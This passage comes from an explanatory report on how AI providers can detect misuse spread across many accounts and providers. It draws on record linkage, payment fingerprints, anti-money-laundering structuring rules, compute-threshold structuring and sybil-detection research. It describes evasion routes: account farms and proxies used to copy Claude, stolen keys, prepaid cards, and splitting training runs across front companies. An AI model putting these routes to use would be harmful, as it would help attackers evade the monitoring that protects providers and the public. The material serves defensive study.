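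Under the newer option, AWS can add up a customer's sessions on Bedrock, but it cannot see what the same people do through a direct account with Anthropic. Anthropic can see the direct account but not the Bedrock sessions. An attacker who uses both routes therefore creates a false split, even unintentionally.

Google's arrangement is less clear. Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud, while Google tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Both can be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data inside Google's cloud. Google does say that model makers run automated investigations on the logs.

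Cloud companies also tend to exempt the customers they know best. Google's negotiated master agreements exempt a customer from prompt logging for ordinary models by default. Microsoft offers reduced monitoring only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Such customers are unlikely to be front companies, but many are large, and one rogue employee or stolen key is hardest to notice in a large organisation.

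Gateways, which pass a business's requests to several companies' models, add another layer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a single code that the gateway forwards to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the form each one expects. If a business using the gateway OpenRouter sends no codes, all its users share one identity when their requests reach the provider. OpenRouter warns that one user's violation can then block the whole account. Because a gateway also handles the same person's requests to rival models, it could in principle add them up across providers, which no single provider can do.

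### Verifying who is behind an organisation

Suspending an organisation achieves little if its owner can open another one the next day. OpenAI therefore requires verification for some models and features. According to its *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for official business documents, a physical government-issued ID, a selfie, or a combination of these, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Singh (2025) reported a looser earlier rule in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, under which an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Under the current rule, an attacker who wants five verified organisations needs five people willing to show their IDs, or five convincing forgeries.

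The rule also restricts honest users. A consultant who sets up systems for two clients can verify only one of them, and OpenAI does not allow its staff to override a result. Organisations that fail verification keep the access they already had, which limits the harm to them but also means that verification protects only the products that require it.

Verification establishes who set up an organisation but not who is using it today. Verification would not have exposed the stolen keys used in the campaign against European political parties, because the keys belonged to genuine customers.

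## What do shared payment details and devices reveal about who controls an account?

A payment record shows who is paying for an account this month, which can be a better clue to who controls it now than an identity check done when it was opened. If 40 accounts under different names are all charged to one card, the provider has good reason to ask whether one person runs them. Shared payment methods were one such clue in the answer-harvesting campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

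### Matching cards without storing card numbers

Most online businesses avoid storing card numbers because a thief could use them to buy things. Instead, the customer types the number into a form run by a payment processor. The processor keeps the number and gives the business a "fingerprint", a code that is the same each time that card number is entered. Stripe's *How can I detect duplicate cards or bank accounts?* advises businesses to save these codes and search for a match whenever someone adds a card. The fingerprint doesn't change when a card is renewed with the same number and a later expiry date.

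An ordinary hash of the card number would make a poor fingerprint because an attacker could recover the number by guessing. Most card numbers have 16 digits, but the first six or more identify the issuer, and order records often show the last four. That leaves at most a million possibilities per issuer code, and a computer can hash them all in moments. The consultancy Sikich describes how over 95% of full card numbers were recovered from 500,000 order records that held only the last four digits and a hash. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, without which nobody can test a guess. The card industry's security standard has required keys for hashed card numbers since 31 March 2025, a deadline given in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply* (2023).

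Stripe normally gives each business a different fingerprint for the same card, so two AI providers can't find a shared customer by comparing fingerprints. Stripe, however, sees the card at both. Its fraud-prevention product, Radar, uses signs of earlier abuse from across Stripe's network (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). A payment processor can therefore link accounts at different providers even when the providers can't.

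Mobile wallets cause false splits even when nobody is hiding anything. Apple Pay and Google Pay can replace the card number with a substitute called a token, and Stripe warns developers that the fingerprint may then correspond to the token instead of the card. Someone who types in a card for one account and uses Apple Pay for the next can look like two payers.

The card networks' remedy is the Payment Account Reference, a code that links a card number to its tokens and to any later numbers on the same customer account. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Is Payment Account Reference as defined by EMVCo considered PCI Account Data?*, nobody can make a payment with this code or recover the card number from it. Visa's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* describes one reference for the life of an account, covering physical and virtual versions of the card. Mastercard's *Payment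 Account Reference Inquiry* describes one reference per card number, so a virtual card with its own number might still look separate.

### Why a card is harder to replace than an email address

Anyone can create a new email address for free in a minute, but an ordinary bank card requires an account with a bank that has checked the customer's identity, and most people have only a few cards.

Prepaid and virtual cards are easier to get than ordinary bank cards. Shops sell prepaid cards, sometimes with little or no identity check, and one bank customer may be able to create many virtual card numbers. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* mentions prepaid cards as a common choice for people who start free trials without intending to pay. A card's leading digits can help identify its type, and Lin and Wang explain in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that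 Stripe uses number ranges to recognise virtual-card brands. If two accounts use different prepaid cards, that is weak evidence that they have different owners. But honest customers also use prepaid cards, for budgeting or privacy, so the card type alone is a bad reason to refuse anyone.

Requiring a payment card has not stopped people from opening extra accounts. Bakouch reports that Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, in which one person opens several accounts to reuse an offer or to spread out activity on stolen cards. A Stripe executive told the publication Every the figure was about 7%. The gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on definitions or timing. Both figures also come from Stripe, which sells a product to fix the problem.

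Much of this abuse seems to be aimed at getting free computing. Lin and Wang report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months and saved an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 a trial. If a trial is worth only $8, even a modest cost for each new card makes the abuse unprofitable, but a state espionage group could easily afford it. Common ownership is also weak evidence of serious harm, because many people with several accounts only want more free use.

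### When the payer is not the user

A parent's card may pay for a whole family's accounts, and a company card may pay for hundreds of employees who signed up separately. A provider that treats each card as one person would count the whole family, or all the employees, as a single user.

Stolen cards can hide real links between accounts and create false ones. A thief with ten stolen numbers can pay for ten accounts that have no card in common, and two thieves who bought the same number from a criminal marketplace share a card without knowing each other. The name on the payments is the victim's, so once a bank reports a card stolen, the provider should stop treating the cardholder as the likely owner of the accounts. It can still use the shared card as a reason to check whether the same person or group controls them.

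When a reseller pays for accounts, the payment details lead to the reseller. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed attempts to copy Claude's abilities with unrelated customers' requests. Even if the network had paid for every account with one card, the shared card would have identified only the network, and Anthropic would still have needed other evidence to tell the network's customers apart.

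Free accounts may have no payment details. A phone number could be used instead, but OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that people no longer need to verify one to open or use a ChatGPT account. OpenAI requires phone verification only for a user's first API key. For someone who uses only free ChatGPT, the company may have to rely on email addresses, devices and network addresses.

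### How much should a shared card count?

Statisticians faced a similar problem when they had two files about the same population, with spelling mistakes and no common ID number, and had to decide which records described the same person. Fellegi and Sunter published the standard solution in *A Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969.

For each attribute, such as a surname, they compare two probabilities. One, called *m*, is the chance that two records agree on it when they belong to the same person. The other, *u*, is the chance that they agree when they belong to different people. The ratio *m*/*u* measures the strength of the evidence:

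new odds = old odds × *m*/*u*

If a provider has a million accounts, and each account shares a controller with one other account on average, the odds that two randomly chosen accounts share a controller are about 1 to 1,000,000.

1. **The card.** Suppose 60% of pairs with the same controller share a card, against 1 in 100,000 pairs with different controllers. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.00001 = 60,000. A shared card raises the odds to 0.06 to 1, which is a probability of 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or about 6%.
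2. **The network address.** Suppose 50% of pairs with the same controller share an address, against 1 in 1,000 of the others. The ratio is 500. If the two attributes are independent, the odds become 0.06 × 500 = 30 to 1, or about 97%.

The card alone gives such a low figure because almost all pairs of accounts have different controllers. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and only 500,000 of those have the same controller.

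| Pairs that share | Same controller | Different controllers | Probability of the same controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A card | 300,000 | 5 million | about 6% |
| A card and an address, if independent | 150,000 | 5,000 | about 97% |

Even at 97%, the provider would wrongly link 5,000 pairs.

Fellegi and Sunter take logarithms, so each attribute adds a weight instead of multiplying the odds. In base 10, the example starts at −6, the card adds 4.8 and the address adds 2.7, for a total of about 1.5. An attribute that differs between the accounts has a negative weight, but often a small one. Since 40% of pairs with the same controller use different cards, finding different cards only multiplies the odds by 0.4. If one account has no card, the weight is zero, so a free account's missing card doesn't count as evidence that the accounts have different controllers.

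The Fellegi-Sunter rule uses an upper and a lower threshold to sort pairs into links, non-links and possible links. People review the possible links by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of false links and false non-links, no other rule using the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs to review.

They also showed that a match on a rare surname should count for more than a match on a common one, and the same is true of cards. The ratio is approximately *m* divided by the share of all accounts that have the matching value. With a million accounts, a card on ten of them has a ratio of 60,000, but a card on 1,000 of them has a ratio of 600. This adjustment greatly reduces the risk of treating a large employer's staff as one person.

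The values of *m* are less reliable here than in a census, because an attacker can deliberately pay for each account differently, while people filling in a census form don't choose a surname to defeat the matching. A provider that estimates *m* from the groups it has caught will also miss what careful groups do, so it may treat different cards as stronger evidence of separate control than they are.

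### Why 97% is too high for a household or office

The 97% figure assumes that, among pairs of accounts with different controllers, those that share a card are no more likely than others to share an address. In a household or an office, they are far more likely to. Ten firms that each put 1,000 separate staff accounts on one card would produce about 5 million card-sharing pairs, enough to account for every such pair in the example. Most of those colleagues might also share an address because they use the office network.

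The table below assumes a constant 150,000 pairs that have the same controller and share both a card and an address. It varies only how often card-sharing pairs with different controllers also share an address.

| Card-sharing pairs with different controllers that also share an address | Number of such pairs | Probability of the same controller, given both matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independence) | 5,000 | 97% |
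| 1% | 50,000 | 75% |
| 10% | 500,000 | 23% |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 6% |

In the last row, the matching address adds no information beyond the matching card, because both show that the two people belong to the same firm or family.

Census statisticians had the same problem when linking records. Winkler (1994), in *Advanced Methods for Record Linkage*, reports that when software sorted pairs of records into two classes, it often put pairs from the same household in one class and all other pairs in the other, because agreement on surname, street, house number and phone outweighed the details that distinguish individuals, such as first name, age and sex. One remedy was to add a third class for different people in the same household, such as a husband and wife.

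A provider could do the same, with classes for one person, for different people in one household or firm, and for strangers. A shared card and address would rule out most strangers. The provider would then need something more personal, such as a laptop that only one person uses, to tell colleagues apart. Weighting by rarity can't distinguish a couple from one person with two accounts, because the couple's card and home address may each appear on only two accounts.

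### What payment-fraud research has measured

The best measured evidence comes from Alipay, the Chinese payment service. In *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested whether shared devices could expose malicious accounts among new registrations. Their simplest method linked accounts that had logged in on the same device, dropped links between accounts active at different hours, and scored each account by the size of its group.

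Group size worked well for the largest groups, one of which had 1,538 accounts, but poorly for small ones. Over four weekly tests, group size alone had an F1 between 0.50 and 0.58. A conventional classifier that combined group size with each account's activity and background scored between 0.66 and 0.77. The researchers' neural network, which also learned from the activity of nearby accounts and weighted each type of device separately, scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Much of the improvement therefore came from considering the accounts' activity in addition to what they shared.

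One group in Liu and colleagues' data connected 27 accounts, of which 20 were normal and seven malicious, so banning the whole group would have hit about three innocent accounts for every malicious one. They also found that some types of device were much more informative than others. Their network gave the most useful of its six types a weight of 0.44 and the least useful about 0.01.

Each day, Alipay treated the 10,000 highest-scoring new accounts as risky, and its security department judged over 98% of those classifications correct. That could still mean nearly 200 mistakes a day. An AI provider may get worse results, because Alipay's phone app could read SIM and hardware identifiers that a website cannot. The labels also recorded whether an account was malicious, not whether two accounts had the same controller.

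### Cards, phones, devices and network addresses compared

| Attribute | Which accounts have it | Cost to replace | Innocent people who may share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Paid accounts and trials that require a card | High for a bank card, lower for prepaid or virtual cards | A family, or a firm's whole staff |
| Phone number | Only where the provider asks for one | From a few cents to several dollars per verification | Usually few; sometimes a family or small office |
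| Device | Most people using an app or website; business software usually connects from a server | The price of another device, or less if the attacker can disguise one | A household, or users of a library computer |
| Network address | Every connection | Very low, and addresses often change by themselves | From one household to thousands of strangers |

A phone check reveals that one attacker controls several accounts only if the attacker reuses a number, and it adds only a small cost to each account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for passing a text-message check in the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan. Prices are low partly because sellers can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Platforms can block many virtual numbers, but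 numbers on physical SIM cards look much like any other customer's.

Network addresses are available for every account but are the hardest of these signals to interpret. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, looked for addresses whose hourly traffic followed a smooth daily curve, because the combined traffic of many people is less erratic than one household's. They found that 1.6% of active addresses in IPv4, the older and scarcer address system, carried 41.1% of requests to a large content-delivery network. Each of those addresses probably served at least 50 to 100 subscribers, and the method was designed to miss some shared addresses rather than overcount them.

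Sharing also varies by region, so a single ratio such as the example's 500 would be wrong almost everywhere. Heavily shared addresses carried 29% of IPv4 traffic in Europe, over half in Africa and Asia, and 97% in Somalia. Using one worldwide weight would therefore overstate the evidence against people in countries with few addresses. In the newer system, IPv6, heavily shared addresses carried only 5.6% of traffic, though one large American provider sent 47% of its IPv6 traffic through them.

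The same person's IP address also changes. *WikIPedia* (2025), a study of the addresses that Wikimedia sites recorded for edits, found that about 52% of IPv4 addresses and 64% of IPv6 addresses appeared only once. Some belonged to people who made a single edit, but standard advice is for devices to use random, short-lived IPv6 addresses. A provider can avoid many cases of mistaking one person for several by comparing only the first half of an IPv6 address, which usually identifies a home or office network. However, everyone on that network then matches.

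## How do anti-money-laundering rules add up transactions that have been split?

Banks have faced a version of this problem since 1970, when the US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank must file a report with the government when someone pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Some people split a large sum into smaller ones to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. US law has a rule for adding transactions up, makes it a crime to split them in order to avoid the report, and requires banks to report suspicions.

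### What a bank must add together

*Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, and all its domestic branches count as one bank.

Suppose one bank receives four cash deposits on a Tuesday.

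| Branch | Who brings the cash | Whose account receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ana | Ana | $5,000 |
| South | Ana | The bakery that employs her | $6,000 |
| East | Ben | The bakery | $3,000 |
| West | Carla | Carla | $4,000 |

If the bank knows that Ana made the first two deposits, it must report them because they total $11,000, even though she used two branches and two accounts. The bakery received only $9,000, which is below the threshold. Carla's $4,000 counts separately unless the bank knows that she was depositing the bakery's takings. In that case the bakery's total is $13,000, and the bank must report that too.

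The duty to report would disappear if Ana made her second deposit on Wednesday or at another bank, because no total would pass $10,000. Deposits made on Saturday and Sunday count towards the next business day, so someone who deposits $4,000 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday reaches $12,000. Someone who does the same from Monday to Wednesday never has more than $4,000 counted for a single day.

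The unit of aggregation is one person's cash at one bank on one day. This unit produces many false splits, but it is easy to apply, and if a total is mistaken, the bank only files an unnecessary form.

The threshold has stayed at $10,000 while prices have risen more than eightfold. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that a proposed rule from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, left the threshold unchanged. Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that FinCEN's director said in July senior officials might still act. The regulation still set the threshold at $10,000 in August. For certain money services businesses near the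 Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico, FinCEN has lowered the threshold and requires reports of cash transactions of $1,000 or more, as Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*.

### When separate companies count as one

How transactions are added up depends on who counts as a "person", which is hard to decide when someone owns several companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) describes a man who owned three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each had its own tax number and bank account, but when one account ran short, employees withdrew cash from whichever of the others had money. One account also paid the wages for all three businesses. FinCEN told the bank to treat the three businesses as one person.

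FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) later gave more general advice. It tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can abandon that presumption based on what it learns in the ordinary course of business, for example that the companies share staff and an address, that one repeatedly pays another's expenses, or that the owner pays personal bills from the business accounts. FinCEN gives no weights or probabilities like those used in record linkage, so two banks could reach different answers from the same facts.

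AI providers could use a similar test. A shared payment card, like a shared owner, would be a reason to look more closely. It would be stronger evidence if the accounts were used as a common pool, for instance if half-finished jobs were regularly moved to another account when one reached its usage limit.

Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank that adds up transactions across companies also still lists each company separately. In one example, a bank decides that Companies A and B are not independent. Employees deposit $6,000 for A and $5,000 for B on the same day, and the bank reports a single total of $11,000 but lists the two companies in separate sections of the form. If the bank later finds that it was wrong to combine them, the report still shows which companies it combined.

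### The role of purpose

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank, so the counting rule did not require any bank to file a report.

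The Code of Federal Regulations' *Structured transactions* separately bans structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The ban applies to any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

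Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports, but argued that he had not known it was a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government had to prove he knew, because the penalty clause then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". The majority observed that people may split deposits for ordinary reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and someone else might fear burglars or want to hide savings from a former spouse.

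Congress responded later that year by giving structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to prevent a report, but no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The shopkeeper would therefore be guilty even if she earned every dollar honestly.

Banks cannot know what their customers intend, so they must report suspicions. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it was designed to evade reporting requirements. Transactions close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file.

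| | Counting rule | Structuring offence | Duty to report suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than $10,000 in cash | Any amount of cash | At least $5,000 |
| Period | One business day | One or more days | No fixed period |
| Scope | One bank, including its branches | One or more banks | Activity at or through one bank |
| Purpose | Irrelevant | Prosecutors must prove it | The bank needs only a reason to suspect it |
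| Result | A report | Prison, a fine or loss of the money | A report |

### When investigators relied on the pattern alone

The government can also confiscate structured money through a civil case, without convicting anyone. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, did this in hundreds of investigations in the early 2010s. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined a random sample of 306 of these investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could classify the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than the alleged structuring. Investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231,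 the government kept $17.1 million.

Investigators usually seized the money first and asked questions later. TIGTA reviewed the documents that had justified 235 of the seizures:

- 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000.
- 87 showed that a bank had already reported a same-day total over $10,000, so the counting rule had worked.
- 68 included single transactions over $10,000, which is odd behaviour for someone trying to avoid reports.
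- Only six contained evidence that anyone had interviewed the owner beforehand.

In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. Many of these people had probably committed structuring as Congress defined it, so the 91% is not a false-positive rate for that offence. The deposit pattern was a reasonable detector of structuring but a very poor detector of the drug dealing, fraud and tax evasion that the reports are meant to expose. The audit covered only cases that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how often banks' alerts were wrong.

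In 54 investigations, owners gave innocent explanations, such as buying stock or complying with the terms of an insurance policy. TIGTA found evidence that agents had considered the explanation in only 11 of these. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful funds got as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds, which gave them a reason to favour quick seizures over difficult investigations.

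The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop pursuing money from legal sources unless the circumstances were exceptional. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later invited about 1,800 owners to apply for their money back, and the Department of Justice (2018) reviewed petitions in 256 cases that had gone through the courts.

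Congress made the restriction permanent in 2019 by adding it to the U.S. Code. According to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, the IRS can seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner is entitled to a hearing. Congress changed only how much evidence the IRS needs to seize money, so banks still add up transactions as before and structuring is still a crime.

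### The EU's "linked transactions"

European law depends more on what the transactions have in common. Under the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, a bank must check the identity of a one-off customer who carries out a transaction of €15,000 or more, whether in one operation or in several that appear to be linked. A 2024 EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, lowers this threshold to €10,000. It defines linked transactions as those with the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period.

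Suppose three people each bring €4,000 in cash to the same money-transfer shop on different days, and all send it to one person abroad. A rule like the American one would not add these transfers up, because the senders and days differ. The EU definition might link them through their common recipient, which makes it more like a task signature than a user total. It could catch a group that a total for each sender would miss, but it could also cover three cousins sending money to their grandmother. Wrongly linking the cousins' transfers would do less harm if it led to an identity check than if it led to a seizure.

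### Adding up across banks

Even with a good rule, banks miss people like Ratzlaf if each bank checks only its own records. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets American banks share information about suspected money laundering. Since 2024, six large banks in Singapore have used a platform called COSMIC to exchange details of customers who show certain warning signs. Under both schemes, a bank must notice something suspicious before it shares anything, so they help little when each bank holds only an ordinary-looking fragment. An AI provider has the same problem if it logs only the requests that its classifiers have already flagged.

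In 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland to try pooling data before anyone was under suspicion. It combined their business customers' payment records under pseudonyms and looked for patterns that no single bank could see, such as money moving through companies at several banks. It then sent alerts to the banks, which could identify the customers and investigate.

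The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that a bill to allow wider pooling would make mass surveillance by banks possible. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the project down because the new EU regulation largely limits this kind of sharing to customers who already present a higher risk. The closure is therefore weak evidence about how well pooled detection works.

AI providers would face the same choice if they wanted to find attacks spread across several providers. They could share details of accounts they already suspect, which would help catch known offenders who move between providers. But to find an attack that looks harmless to each provider, they would have to compare the records of many people whom nobody suspects.

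### Where the comparison with money breaks down

Cash is easy to add up because every dollar counts the same. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000, regardless of who made them or why. Harmful capability has no common unit, so Isak and Dressman's detector checks off components instead of adding amounts.

The $10,000 threshold is also public and fixed by law. This makes it easier to evade, but it also helps investigators, because people avoiding it tend to make transactions just below it. AI providers generally don't publish their detection thresholds, and an attacker who doesn't know the threshold has no reason to stay just below it. So a provider can't expect a cluster like the deposits between $9,000 and $10,000.

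Splitting a task into several AI requests is also less suspicious than splitting a deposit. A person with $15,000 to deposit would normally make one trip to the bank, so three trips need an explanation. Programmers, however, routinely divide a large job into small requests because it makes the work easier to check.

Banks must also verify who opens an account, so "by or on behalf of any person" usually refers to someone they can identify. An AI provider that applied the same rule to unverified accounts would often be totaling activity by email address instead of by person.

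### Splitting AI training across cloud accounts

The analogy works much better for the computation used to train a model, because arithmetic operations can be counted. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

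A developer could try to stay below such a threshold by moving a half-trained model from one cloud account to the next, or by training copies on several accounts at once. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect this:

1. The cloud company marks a job as possible training if the customer declares it as training, or if it exceeds a limit on total operations, operations per second or the speed of data transfer between machines. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations for a single job, so that a fragment a hundredth of the full size still registers.
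2. For each customer, the company adds up the operations in possible training jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, because copies of a model that train together have to share updates.
4. If a total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the company marks the customer for inspection.

The speed limit matters because dividing a job over time does not make it run more slowly. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a developer who obeyed it would need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time others would have moved far ahead. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be roughly 10¹⁸ operations per second. To finish in 100 days, a developer would have to run about 11 times faster than that. Splitting that run into 200 half-day jobs would bring each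 one under 10²⁴ operations, but every job would still break the speed limit.

Seferis and Fist argue for this proposal but ran no experiments, and they leave several of the limits for others to set. The method would also produce false alarms. A company that ran 50 unrelated jobs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations each would reach 10²⁶ and face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because very few companies can afford such work, so inspectors could check each case. An AI provider with millions of users couldn't tolerate false alarms as easily.

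Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for training in which the separate parts hardly communicate. Researchers had already cut communication about 500-fold for small models, though Seferis and Fist argue that the remaining traffic would still be noticeable at frontier scale. In late 2024 Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run used about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The thresholds would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

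The method has another weakness, similar to the problem with separate companies in banking. It adds up work under one customer ID, and assumes that cloud companies verify their customers and share records with each other or a regulator. If a developer split the 100-day run equally among 20 front companies, each would do 5 × 10²⁴ operations at about half the speed limit. The cloud companies would mark the jobs as possible training, but no customer's total would come near 10²⁶. The jobs would still have to exchange large amounts of data, and a cloud company could look for that traffic between customers as well as within one customer's account.

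## How are clusters of accounts under common control found?

A shared payment card or device connects two accounts. To find a sybil cluster, in which one actor runs many accounts that pose as separate people, a provider has to use many such connections to group the accounts. The actor is usually trying to make the accounts look unrelated. Social networks faced this problem long before AI services did, but only some of their methods suit a service whose users don't interact with each other.

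### Why one actor can appear as many

In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considered computers that know each other only through the messages they exchange. If no trusted authority certifies who is who, a computer can accept a newcomer only by testing it or by relying on the word of others it has already accepted. Douceur proved that both methods let impostors in:

- A test can demand something costly, such as solving a mathematical puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
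- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, there is no limit at all. The attacker passes once, then uses the same computer to pass again under another name.
- If a newcomer needs recommendations from five accepted members, an attacker who controls five can recommend any number of fakes.

An AI provider can act as the trusted authority that certifies identities, as OpenAI does when it lets each person verify only one organisation. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. But certification is slow and expensive, because someone has to make sure each person gets exactly one identity and cancel any that are lost or stolen.

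For most accounts, providers rely on cheaper tests, such as asking for a card or phone number. Douceur's point about timing applies here too, because someone can use one phone number to pass the check for a hundred accounts, one after another, unless the provider records the number and counts how often it appears. Some fake accounts will pass anyway, and the provider then has to find them from how they connect or behave.

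### Spreading trust through friendships

One family of methods starts from accounts that are known to be real. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents the best-known example, SybilRank, which was designed for social networks. It relies on fakes having few friendships with real people.

1. The network's staff pick some accounts they know are real and divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among them.
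2. In each round, every account passes on all its trust, in equal shares, to its friends.
3. The software stops after a small number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends, since popular accounts collect more anyway, and ranks the accounts by the result.

Suppose Ada, Bo, Cy and Di are real people who are all friends with one another. X, Y and Z are fake accounts that are also all friends with one another, and Di has accepted a friend request from X. The staff give Ada one unit of trust.

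| Account | Friends | Trust after three rounds | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
| Bo and Cy | 3 each | 0.222 each | 0.074 |
| Di | 4 | 0.259 | 0.065 |
| X | 3 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| Y and Z | 2 each | 0.028 each | 0.014 |

Trust can reach the fake accounts only through Di, so after three rounds they have much less trust per friend than the real ones. With enough rounds, every account would end up with 0.05 per friend and the ranking would be useless, so the software has to stop early.

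Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to check accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, as were about 90% of the top 200,000. Because the larger group included around 20,000 real people, Cao and colleagues intended the list for human reviewers, not for automatic bans. At their usual pace of about 300 cases an hour each, the 14 employees could check all 200,000 accounts in about six working days.

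SybilRank's weak point is its assumption about friendships. Boshmaf (2016) describes a later system, Íntegro, that predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and lets less trust flow through them. When Tuenti deployed Íntegro, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Since precision can't exceed 100%, at most about 10% of SybilRank's suspects can have been fake where the gap was that wide, compared with 90% in 2012. *Friend or Faux* (2020) introduces Facebook's SybilEdge, which examines who receives a new account's friend requests and how they respond. It reached an AUC above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests.

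AI services can't copy any of this directly, because their users don't befriend each other. A provider can draw a graph of accounts that share cards, devices or addresses, but sharing a device with a banned account counts against an account, whereas friendship with a real person counts in its favour because fakes struggle to get it. The provider therefore has to spread suspicion outwards from known offenders instead of trust from known customers. Anthropic did this with the reseller's account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, when it traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

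### Finding accounts that act together

The other family of methods looks for accounts that do the same things at the same times. Qiang Cao, who led the work on SybilRank, developed one such method, SynchroTrap, with colleagues at Duke University and Facebook in 2014. They reasoned that someone who runs thousands of accounts has to control them with software, from a limited number of machines and for a few purposes, so the accounts will tend to take similar actions at similar times.

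1. SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page that the account liked or the IP address that it used.
2. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen close together in time.
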